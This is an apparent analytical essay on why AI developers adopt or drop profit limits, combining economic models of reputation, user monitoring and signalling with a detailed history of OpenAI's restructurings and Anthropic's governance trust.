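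An AI developer makes many promises, and buyers can check some much more easily than others. Profit on the visible features can also give the developer a reason to keep its hidden promises, provided that customers who discovered a breach would leave altogether. Suppose the developer earns a premium of 20 per customer. Breaking a hidden promise with λ = 0.01 then costs it an expected 2, so the premium deters a breach that saves 1 but not one that saves 5. On this reasoning, buyers should trust a profitable developer more readily than a struggling one to keep small hidden promises, but they should not rely on reputation alone for a promise that is expensive to keep and hard to check.

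### What makes a reputation worth protecting

The calculation assumes that the seller expects to stay in business indefinitely. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium is large enough to keep the seller honest if everyone knows when it will close. The seller will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only the price of poor quality in that period, which removes the seller's reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. If buyers know only that the seller will close at some point, a premium can still work.

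Many young AI companies have an uncertain future, which raises the premium they would need. In the example with λ = 0.1, a one-in-five chance per period of going out of business for unrelated reasons raises the premium from 20 to 75. Growth lowers the premium because there are more future sales to protect. If sales grow by 5% per period and there is no risk of failure, the premium falls to about 9.5. Reputation should therefore discipline a growing, well-funded developer much better than one about to run out of money. It would also be a weak constraint on a developer whose leaders expected one company to win the whole market within a few years, since they would care little about later sales.

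The premium can survive competition, though sellers may use it differently. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms that cannot win customers by cutting the price spend money on things that would lose their value if the firms were caught cheating, such as advertising, a logo or an expensive carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, and it shows buyers who don't know the seller's costs that the seller has something to lose. Equipment the firm could easily resell is poor collateral, so an AI developer's brand should work better than its computers, which other companies could use.

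A new seller has no reputation to lose. In Shapiro's model, newcomers must sell good quality at the price of poor quality until buyers recognize it, and the later premium repays the loss. With the numbers above, a newcomer loses 20 per unit for an average of 10 periods at λ = 0.1 and 100 periods at λ = 0.01. Founders who cannot wait that long have a reason to look for another way to win trust, such as a legal limit on profit, which they can adopt on the day they start.

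Regulation can lower the premium that reputation requires on better products. Shapiro showed that a minimum quality standard does this by limiting how far a cheating firm can cut quality. If the worst legal product costs 90 to make instead of 80, the saving from cheating halves, and so does the premium at every value of λ. Buyers who would have been content with the cheapest product lose out. The standard must also cover something inspectors can see, or cheating firms will ignore it.

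### Combining a reputation with a profit limit

Neither Shapiro nor Klein and Leffler considered a non-profit seller, but their arithmetic can be extended to one. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a dollar of surplus inside a non-profit is worth only a fraction d of a dollar to its founder. The profit limit reduces the value to the founder of both the saving from cheating and the future premiums in the same proportion, so d cancels out. A founder who cares only about money therefore needs the same premium to stay honest in a non-profit as in an ordinary company.

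The limit does help if the founder also suffers a loss from cheating that is not financial, such as a bad conscience. Call this loss B per unit. The premium needed is then

(r/λ)(cH − cL − B/d)

Suppose that B is 5 and cheating saves 20. At λ = 0.01, when buyers rarely notice poor quality, an ordinary company needs a premium of 150. A non-profit needs a premium of 100 if its founder values each dollar of surplus at 50 cents, and none if its founder values it at 25 cents. At λ = 1 the premiums are 1.5, 1 and zero, so the limit makes almost no difference. Reputation can therefore largely replace a profit limit where buyers soon notice poor quality. Where they rarely notice it, the limit can do much that reputation cannot, but only if the founder has something besides money at stake.

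A cap affects investors in a similar way. Once their returns have reached the cap, they have no financial reason to favor cheating or to protect the developer's reputation.

### How many buyers have to check?

*Consumer monitoring* means that buyers check quality themselves and are willing to leave when it falls. Rogerson (1983) showed in *Reputation and Product Quality* that it can reward good sellers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product, because good sellers lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and gain more new ones through word of mouth.

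Pooling what buyers learn can raise λ greatly. If each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of noticing a fault and would tell all the others, they will almost certainly all find out. But this works only for faults that customers can notice. If a developer secretly trains on its customers' conversations, each customer's chance of noticing is close to zero, so pooling may not help even with a million customers.

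Not every buyer has to check, because a seller who cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones must treat them all well. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a game between AI users and developers that can be used to work out how many careful users are needed for this. Each developer offers either safe or unsafe AI for ten rounds. Some users always adopt it, some never do, and others check what the developer is doing and stop using unsafe AI. After three good rounds, some of those who check do so only a quarter of the time. In the main example, each use of the AI earns the developer 4, safety costs it 0.5, and it pays a fine of 0.1 if its AI is unsafe.

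With a careless user, a developer earns 3.5 per round from safe AI and 3.9 from unsafe AI, so it prefers to be unsafe. A careful user leaves after one round of unsafe AI, which cuts the developer's average to 0.39. If every user is one of these two types, safe AI becomes more profitable once about 11% are careful, which protects the careless users too. If safety costs 2 instead of 0.5, more than half have to be careful.

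The protection disappears if the developer can separate its users. A company that sold one version of a model to businesses with their own testing teams and another to the general public could satisfy the businesses while skimping on the public version.

### When users stop checking

If nearly all developers are safe, users who check a developer's safety every time get the same product as everyone else but spend more effort. Users then have a reason to stop checking, and once they stop, developers have a reason to stop being safe.

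In Bashir and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When it was low, developers soon became safe and stayed that way. At a cost of 0.5 per check, against the benefit of 4 that a user gets from safe AI, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed and then became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, careless users became dominant, developers exploited them, and almost everyone eventually stopped using AI. Safety held up better in a version where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, because a few users kept checking. Under the main settings, it still collapsed when each check cost 2.

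Fines larger than the cost of safety can keep developers safe even when users don't check. But a regulator has to detect violations and impose the fines, and may, like users, prefer to save the effort. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who choose whether to enforce the rules. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, so they gain nothing by enforcing, and developers cut safety however severe the official penalty is. When regulators were rewarded for catching unsafe developers, enforcement rose and fell in cycles in some cases, because regulators relaxed once there was nobody left to catch.

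Alalawi and colleagues got better results when users adopted AI only if the regulator had a good record, which meant that lax regulators lost their funding. Safe development survived when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5, but not reliably when it cost 5, more than the 4 the regulator received when someone adopted AI.

Users must still learn which regulators are any good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists and other commentators who advise them and can either investigate or guess. In this game, a commentator whose audience listens will investigate only if the cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong times the gap in reputation between a right and a wrong recommendation. Suppose guesses are wrong 20% of the time, a correct recommendation adds 3 to a commentator's reputation and a wrong one subtracts 2. The gap is 5, so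 investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. The game assumes that mistaken commentators lose reputation. If the public never finds out whether an AI system was safe, a confident guess is as good for a commentator's career as a careful investigation.

All three games use invented numbers, so they can help show which conditions matter, but not how many real users check or what checking costs them. Bashir and colleagues assume that a check always shows whether the developer is safe, which makes checking look more protective than it would be if a fault were hidden. They also found that unsafe AI can remain widely used indefinitely if it still benefits its users and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. AI that harms third parties can meet both conditions, so cheaper checking would do little to prevent that harm.

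### Sharing profits instead of limiting them

Clients sometimes have difficulty judging quality, as with legal advice. Levin and Tadelis (2005), in *Profit Sharing and the Role of Professional Partnerships*, argue that this is why lawyers, accountants and consultants have so often worked in partnerships, where the senior staff own the firm and divide its profits. This arrangement doesn't limit total profit, but it changes whom the firm wants to hire, which reassures clients about the quality of its people.

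The model in an earlier version, *A Theory of Partnerships* (2002), can be illustrated with 100 candidates whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm has fixed costs of 1,000. With probability µ, clients see the average ability of the staff and pay a price equal to it. Otherwise they pay a price equal to the average ability they expect.

An ordinary company hires anyone who adds more revenue than the wage of 40. If clients often can't judge quality, a weak recruit brings in nearly the full fee and hardly lowers the price the company can charge, so it hires too many weak people. Clients expect this and pay less. In a partnership, each new partner takes an equal share of the profit, so the existing partners turn away anyone who would bring in less than their own share, even if they would add more than 40.

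| | Company, µ = 1 | Partnership, µ = 1 | Company, µ = 0.5 | Partnership, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 60 | 45 | 80 | 63 |
| Average ability | 70 | 78 | 60 | 68 |
| Gain after wages of 40 each and fixed costs | 800 | 683 | 600 | 795 |

When clients always see quality, the company does better than the partnership, which is too selective in hiring. The partnership does better when clients see quality half the time, because the partners' reluctance to share profits offsets the temptation to hire weak people.

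Partnerships can break down even where they would produce the larger gain. The most able partners share part of what they earn with the others, and they leave if rival firms offer them their full value. Levin and Tadelis suggest that this happened in American law. Companies hired better in-house lawyers, who judged outside firms more critically, and the in-house jobs drew partners away. Law firms moved from equal or seniority-based shares towards paying partners for the business they brought in. Several large investment banks, including Salomon Brothers and Morgan Stanley, sold their partnerships to outside investors in the 1980s, when competition for staff had increased and trading may have required more capital. These changes fit the theory, but they happened together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

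AI developers also depend on a few highly skilled people whose work customers cannot easily assess, so under the theory they have some reason to share profits among staff. But rivals bid heavily for the same people, and AI developers need far more outside capital than law firms do. These pressures made other kinds of firm give up the partnership form.

### What does the choice of form reveal?

A profit limit may also reassure people by revealing something about the founder who chose it. In economics and biology, a *signal* is an observable act or feature that others use to judge its sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this idea to AI developers that want to show that their work benefits society. Publishing ethical principles is not enough, because a company that doesn't intend to follow them can publish the same ones.

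People can learn more from a signal if it is difficult or expensive to fake. Rosenstock's example is a gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator, which a weak gazelle could not do. The bright colors of poisonous frogs are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them.

A founder's choice of legal form works the same way. Suppose that being trusted is worth $30 million to a new developer's founder. A strict profit limit would cost $10 million to a founder who would have spent most of the money on the mission anyway, and $100 million to one who wants to be rich. Only the first would accept the limit, so outsiders could tell the two apart. If public benefit corporation status cost either founder $1 million, both would adopt it, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. The low cost is realistic because the status restricts founders so little.

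A strict limit can become a cheap signal if the founder expects to remove it. If there is an 80% chance that the limit will be removed before it affects the founder, its expected cost to the greedy founder falls from $100 million to $20 million. That is less than the value of being trusted, so the greedy founder adopts it too. A cap set so high that profits will probably never reach it has the same weakness. People judging a developer should therefore consider how hard the limit would be to change as well as how strict it is today.

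Rosenstock notes that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may interpret the same signal differently. Staff are probably best placed to test it, since they can compare the charter with the decisions they see at work. They also bear some of the cost if they hold shares. Donors have less information, but the legal rule protects their gift even if they have misjudged the founder.

Regulators can demand documents, so they should have less need to rely on signals such as a developer's legal form. If they treated mission-led developers more leniently, every developer would have a reason to look mission-led. Customers probably learn the least from legal form, because many will choose a model for its price and performance without knowing who owns the developer or whether its profits are limited. A developer's legal form may therefore help it mostly with recruitment and fundraising, and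 very little with sales.

Rewarding a signal can also make it less informative. If governments preferred public benefit corporations when awarding contracts, companies with no interest in the public benefit would convert. Rosenstock suggests looking for signals closely tied to the behavior people care about, and mentions outside audits of the company. An audit also has an advantage over a legal form because it can raise the detection probability. In the earlier example, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the premium needed for honesty from 200 to 20, whatever the founder's motives.

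Rosenstock warns that good signals may be incompatible with competitive success, and a developer that gave up too much capital or talent to prove its sincerity might lose its influence over how others build AI.

### Who adopts a limit, and when do they drop it?

The table compares these ideas with the theories of why founders limit profit. The work on reputation, user monitoring and signals does not directly address non-profits or capped-profit companies, so those rows show what it implies for them.

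| Theory | Who adopts a limit | When they drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract failure (Hansmann) | Sellers whose customers cannot check quality and cannot easily leave | When customers can protect themselves or will no longer pay more for the form |
| One-time sale (Glaeser and Shleifer) | Founders in small markets or dependent on gifts, especially those with strong convictions | When the market becomes valuable enough |
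| Purpose (Hwang and Lund) | Founders whose staff work harder, or for less, because of the mission | When people stop believing in the mission; growth alone need not end it |
| Capital needs (Weiss) | Developers that need little outside money | When they need large investments |
| Reputation (Klein and Leffler; Shapiro) | New developers without a record, and founders with a conscience whose failures buyers would rarely notice | When the developer has profits to lose and buyers notice poor quality quickly |
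| User monitoring (Bashir and colleagues) | Developers whose users find checking too expensive | When checking becomes cheap, or fines exceed the cost of safety |
| Profit sharing (Levin and Tadelis) | Firms whose clients cannot judge the staff; they share profits without limiting them | When clients become better informed, rivals bid for the best staff or, perhaps, capital needs grow |
| Signalling (Rosenstock) | Sincere founders, if the limit would cost an insincere founder more than trust is worth | When it no longer wins staff, donors or goodwill, or insincere rivals can copy it cheaply |

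## Why did OpenAI change its form twice?

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, placed a capped-profit company under the charity in 2019, and turned that company into a public benefit corporation without profit caps in 2025. The founders' private arguments about these choices are unusually well known because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, later sued the company, and both sides have published emails and diary entries from the early years. Each side picked extracts that helped its case, but the founders wrote them long before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of motives than most of what OpenAI or Musk has announced since.

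### The charity of 2015

In November 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a Delaware non-profit to Musk. Its board would include the two of them, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders, and would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal, and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

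OpenAI adopted Altman's version. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and argued that researchers without financial obligations could focus better on doing good. The certificate of incorporation, quoted in Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026), was stricter. Under one clause, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and another irrevocably dedicates its property to safe AI research.

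The charitable form also helped with hiring. In *Profit or Purpose* (2025), an episode of the economics podcast Capitalisn't, the non-profit lawyer Rose Chan Loui retells a story about Greg Brockman, another co-founder, offering ten AI researchers jobs at salaries far below what Google or Microsoft would have paid. Nine accepted. The story is secondhand, but it fits Hwang and Lund's claim that people will work for less if they believe in the cause.

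Donors gave the non-profit $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses each provided at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts. At first the founders thought this kind of funding would be enough. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less. A laboratory that mainly needs talent, and can recruit it cheaply as a charity, has little reason to change its legal form.

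### The quarrel of 2017

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power mattered. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

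The founders immediately began to discuss a for-profit company, long before they had a product to sell. On July 13, 2017, Brockman recorded that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might not be right now, and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman wrote to Musk that the non-profit should last until the end of the year and that a for-profit business in research and hardware should follow in 2018. In August OpenAI's software beat the best human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, which Musk called the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

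They could not agree on who would own the new company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. In September he registered a public benefit corporation for the new company, but the others rejected his terms. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes of a call that month, in which Musk wanted to move to "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company. He also said it was vital not to lose the "moral high ground". So Musk too expected OpenAI to leave its original form, but he wanted to keep the public goodwill that came with it.

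Brockman's diary has drawn the most attention. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the lines that the judge quoted when she sent Musk's case to trial in January 2026. In September 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

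The two sides disagree about what that second entry means. Roytburg writes that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. OpenAI replies that Musk had asked for a commitment, that Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make one, and that nobody did. The longer extract partly supports OpenAI, since Brockman goes on to plan a more honest statement that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But he also admits that Musk could "correctly" complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him.

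In the same notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. The shortage of capital was therefore still a forecast, though a plausible one, because Musk told him that other rich people had barely contributed and would "run to the hills" when they heard $10 billion. Brockman's first choice was a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure, followed by a non-profit with plenty of funding, and then leaving to start something else.

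In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling new digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering, which would have needed a for-profit subsidiary, but they soon dropped the idea. Musk resigned in February, and in December he told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

### The cap of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that the non-profit's board would control. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff in the following years, and knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. A capped-profit company could sell investors a share of its returns and give employees "startup-like equity". Most of the staff moved into the partnership, which had about 100 employees. The non-profit's reported expenses fell from $51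 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026).

To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI added a rule that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The new company raised over $100 million in its first round, from investors including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft added $1 billion in July. OpenAI thought at the time that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times all the cash its donors had given. *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (Vanian, 2019) takes its title from a remark by Altman. According to the article, the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion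 a year. A charity can evidently raise billions, but United Way is a long-established fundraiser, and OpenAI had no such base of regular donors.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each cap separately and expected lower caps in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. A more recent article in The Conversation gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times, which is probably a mistake. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors.

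An investor who put $10 million into the first round could therefore keep at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $5 billion, the non-profit would receive the other $4 billion.

The first investors' cap may not have been fixed, however. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* recounts a 2023 report in The Economist that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change. The table shows what would happen to the $5 billion share if the increases compounded.

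| Yearly increases so far | Cap (multiple of investment) | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 3 | 173 | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 | 249 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $5.0 billion | nothing |

After 13 increases, the cap would pass 1,000 times the investment. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) had asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap, and what would still distinguish it from any other AI startup. A slowly rising cap also gives investors an incentive to delay payouts until it has grown.

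Even a cap of 100 times the investment was less remote than it looked. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would reach the cap at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI achieved in 2025. This overstates their gains, because OpenAI has since sold new shares that reduce each early investor's portion. If that portion had halved, the cap would take effect at $600 billion, a figure OpenAI passed in March 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. The cap cost the first investors almost nothing for years and was about to become expensive when OpenAI removed it.

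### The plan to end non-profit control

In 2020 OpenAI built its first commercial product because investors wanted evidence that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people were using it every week, most of them for free. Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. The non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and a new board began to reconsider OpenAI's structure.

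Investors also began to set conditions. According to The Conversation, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional company with no caps on shareholders' returns. If it kept the caps, OpenAI would have had to repay billions of dollars even though it was spending more than it earned. Chan Loui recalls that the terms originally allowed two years for the change, and that a further funding round in the spring of 2025 moved the deadline to the end of that year.

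In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published on December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control" the business. The non-profit would give up control, receive shares at a fair valuation, and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure. It also objected that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who financed the mission. That restriction was deliberate, since in 2019 OpenAI had made every investor agree that the mission came first.

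Former staff objected to the plan. *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned of "red flags". He worried that a rich non-profit alongside the company would leave the company free to become a normal business, even though its decisions about prices and safety measures also affected the mission. Chan Loui compared the proposed non-profit to the grant-making foundations that many big companies run, and thought its list of good causes had dropped the original purpose of ensuring that AI itself benefits humanity. Musk made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the non-profit arm, which provided a figure to compare with whatever OpenAI offered the non-profit.

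### The reversal and the recapitalization

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up half of the plan. It decided that the non-profit would keep control, which OpenAI (2025) attributed to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars, and that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

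This argument is stronger as a point about raising money than about fairness. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the caps will seldom take effect, so removing them costs the public little and gives investors little. If OpenAI earns enormous profits, the caps would have sent much of that money to the non-profit, however many rivals OpenAI had. But competition matters to investors choosing where to put their money, because a rival without caps can offer the chance of an unlimited return.

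OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. All owners now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it extra shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

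Fortune reported that the deal also lifted a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. In return, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's contract with its largest investor had therefore been an obstacle to raising money, as the caps had.

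Whether the non-profit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table compares a flat 26% with a simplified version of the capped-profit arrangement, in which investors and staff would have received all profits until they reached caps totaling $1 trillion, and the non-profit would have received everything above that. The real total of the caps is not public. The comparison leaves out the warrant and any sale of new shares.

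| Total profits paid out | Non-profit's share with caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the non-profit equally at about $1.35 trillion. Below that, the Foundation is better off with its shares, and it can also spend some of the money now. Above it, investors and staff gain at the Foundation's expense, and the warrant recovers only part of the loss. The cap protected the public mainly in the case the founders most feared in 2015, where one company becomes extraordinarily rich and powerful through AGI. Not For Private Gain describes the same trade-off in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), crediting the restructuring with endowing the non-profit but regretting the loss of a limit on investors'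 influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful.

Critics also argued that the non-profit received too little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cited in Transformer, argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares, because it was selling its claim on the profits of a successful AGI. The Californian health insurer Health Net set a precedent for a larger share when it became a for-profit company in 1992 and regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation.

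### What has changed since

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form, which it filed in November 2025, dropped the word "safely" and the promise about financial return, and gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The scholar who noticed this concluded in The Conversation that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

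The timing does not support that conclusion very well. OpenAI had already dropped "safely" from its short statement of the mission by March 2019, when it added that it would pursue the goal "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Its tax form dropped the word more than six years later. The wording still matters, because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A director who wanted to take a risk could now argue that the mission is about benefits, but would struggle to show that an unsafe AGI benefits all of humanity.

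The Foundation's wealth on paper grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end of the year, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. The New York Times found the figures in a tax filing in December 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By assets, it is the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain calculates that the pledge is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, while American law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5%.

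The Foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, not its 26% stake, and OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, which has no reason to favour the company, found that the Foundation still had this power and that OpenAI had not amended the company's charter since the restructuring. Some articles nevertheless give the impression that the Foundation has lost control. One in The Conversation infers from the 26% stake that the non-profit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, although it also mentions that the Foundation appoints the whole board.

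A stock market listing could raise the question again. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 but had not set a date. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a report that Altman considers a listing before 2027 unlikely. OpenAI cannot reduce the rights of the Class N stock without the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights will survive a listing.

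### Did OpenAI need the money?

The need for capital is a convincing explanation for the 2019 change. In 2017 Sutskever privately told colleagues, whom he had no reason to mislead, that OpenAI needed more computers, and the cost was far more than donors had given. Musk, who now objects to the result, reached the same conclusion at the time. Later events confirmed the need, and even the estimate of $10 billion was much too low.

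The need for capital explains the second change less completely. Luigi Zingales, an economist who co-hosts Capitalisn't, observed that OpenAI had raised enormous sums under the old structure and asked why new investors needed the non-profit out of the way. Non-profit control reduces profits only when the board stops something lucrative because it would harm humanity, and the public would want the board in charge in those cases.

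Events after May 2025 support Zingales on this point. In December 2024 OpenAI had presented a structure without non-profit control as the way to raise the necessary capital. It then left the non-profit in control, removed the caps, and raised $122 billion in a single round. Investors evidently did not need the non-profit to give up control, though they may have minded its control less because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board.

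Zingales thought that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment was hardly a limit, but later investors had lower caps. If someone who invested in 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, had a cap of five times, it would have taken effect at a valuation of about $785 billion, or somewhat more after allowing for new shares. OpenAI had passed $785 billion by March 2026. An investor risking billions on a company with heavy losses could reasonably refuse such terms, particularly if a rival offered shares without a cap.

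OpenAI needed so much capital because its founders decided to stay at the forefront of AI development. A non-profit that studied safety or advised governments would not have needed hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's charter also gives it the option to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. In 2019 OpenAI told investors that it might merge with such an organization even if that reduced their payouts to zero.

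### Was the profit limit worth less than before?

A limit on profit can also disappear because it no longer wins enough trust to be worth keeping. In 2015 OpenAI had no products, and its main task was to persuade researchers and donors to choose it over richer companies. The charitable form did this well. By 2019 OpenAI wanted to offer staff equity, which suggests that the mission alone was no longer enough to attract and keep them. By 2024 most of its money came from investors and customers. Investors wanted the limit removed, and ordinary ChatGPT users probably did not care about it.

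At the same time, the limit on profits began to cost the founders more. When OpenAI was a small laboratory, they gave up profits that might never exist. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this pattern.

Sales after the recapitalization are consistent with this account. SmartAsset reports annualized revenue of more than $40 billion in 2026, so customers did not leave in large numbers when OpenAI removed its profit caps. This is weak evidence, because demand for AI grew everywhere, some customers may have left unnoticed, and few would have known about the caps.

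But OpenAI kept advertising the non-profit, which suggests that it was still useful as a signal. Altman opened his May 2025 letter by writing that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", and in October the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The law required OpenAI to compensate the charity, but not to publicize it this much. A large foundation with a fixed share may be a cheaper way to earn goodwill than a cap. Investors know what it costs them, and the public finds grants for medical research easier to understand than a limit on returns.

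### Did the founders intend it from the start?

Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of taking charitable donations while planning to enrich themselves. There is little evidence of such a plan in 2015. Altman proposed the non-profit, Musk suggested adding an ordinary company, and Sutskever's emails from early 2016 show that he did not yet expect to need vast computers. A founder who secretly wanted a conventional startup could have opened one in 2015, as many others did, without risking a legal fight over charitable assets.

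There is strong evidence that by the summer of 2017, less than two years after the founding, all the main founders wanted some kind of for-profit company, and Brockman had proposed a date for it. Yet that year Altman still told an interviewer, as Latsonas quotes him, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Donors and recruits who relied on that statement did not know that the founders were negotiating over shares.

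Brockman's question about how to reach $1 billion shows that he cared about money, but not that money decided the matter. In the same months he worried that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt", and he ranked a well-funded non-profit above leaving. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law whom Roytburg interviewed, pointed out that a charity may own a profitable subsidiary. Musk would therefore have to show that someone had explicitly promised him there would never be one. A court has to settle whether that promise was made, but a donor or employee deciding how far to trust the next promise may reasonably care more about how soon the founders began looking for a way out of the non-profit form.

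The documents also help separate Glaeser and Shleifer's account, in which founders want more of the profit, from Weiss's, in which investors will not invest without a larger share of it. The evidence for 2025 fits Weiss's account better, since the investors of 2024 wrote the removal of the caps into their terms, and Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company. But other insiders did gain, Brockman most of all. OpenAI's negotiators also had little reason to resist a condition that would make their colleagues richer, so the clause does not show how hard the investors had to push for it.

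## Why did other AI developers choose differently?

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI under its profit cap, but they did not cap their own investors' returns. Instead, they tried to protect the company's mission through the choice of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought safety and commercial success went together, because a company could lead on safety only if it also led on technology and sales. The three lawyers helped design the trust, so they knew the founders' thinking firsthand, but they were also describing a client.

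Anthropic's other reason was the risk of harm to people outside the company. In 2023 it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can usually negotiate terms that account for how a deal affects them. The general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expected AI to affect outsiders on an unprecedented scale, before laws and social norms had adapted. Third-party harm gives the selfish founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model no reason to limit profit. A founder worried mainly about strangers has more reason to change who appoints the board.

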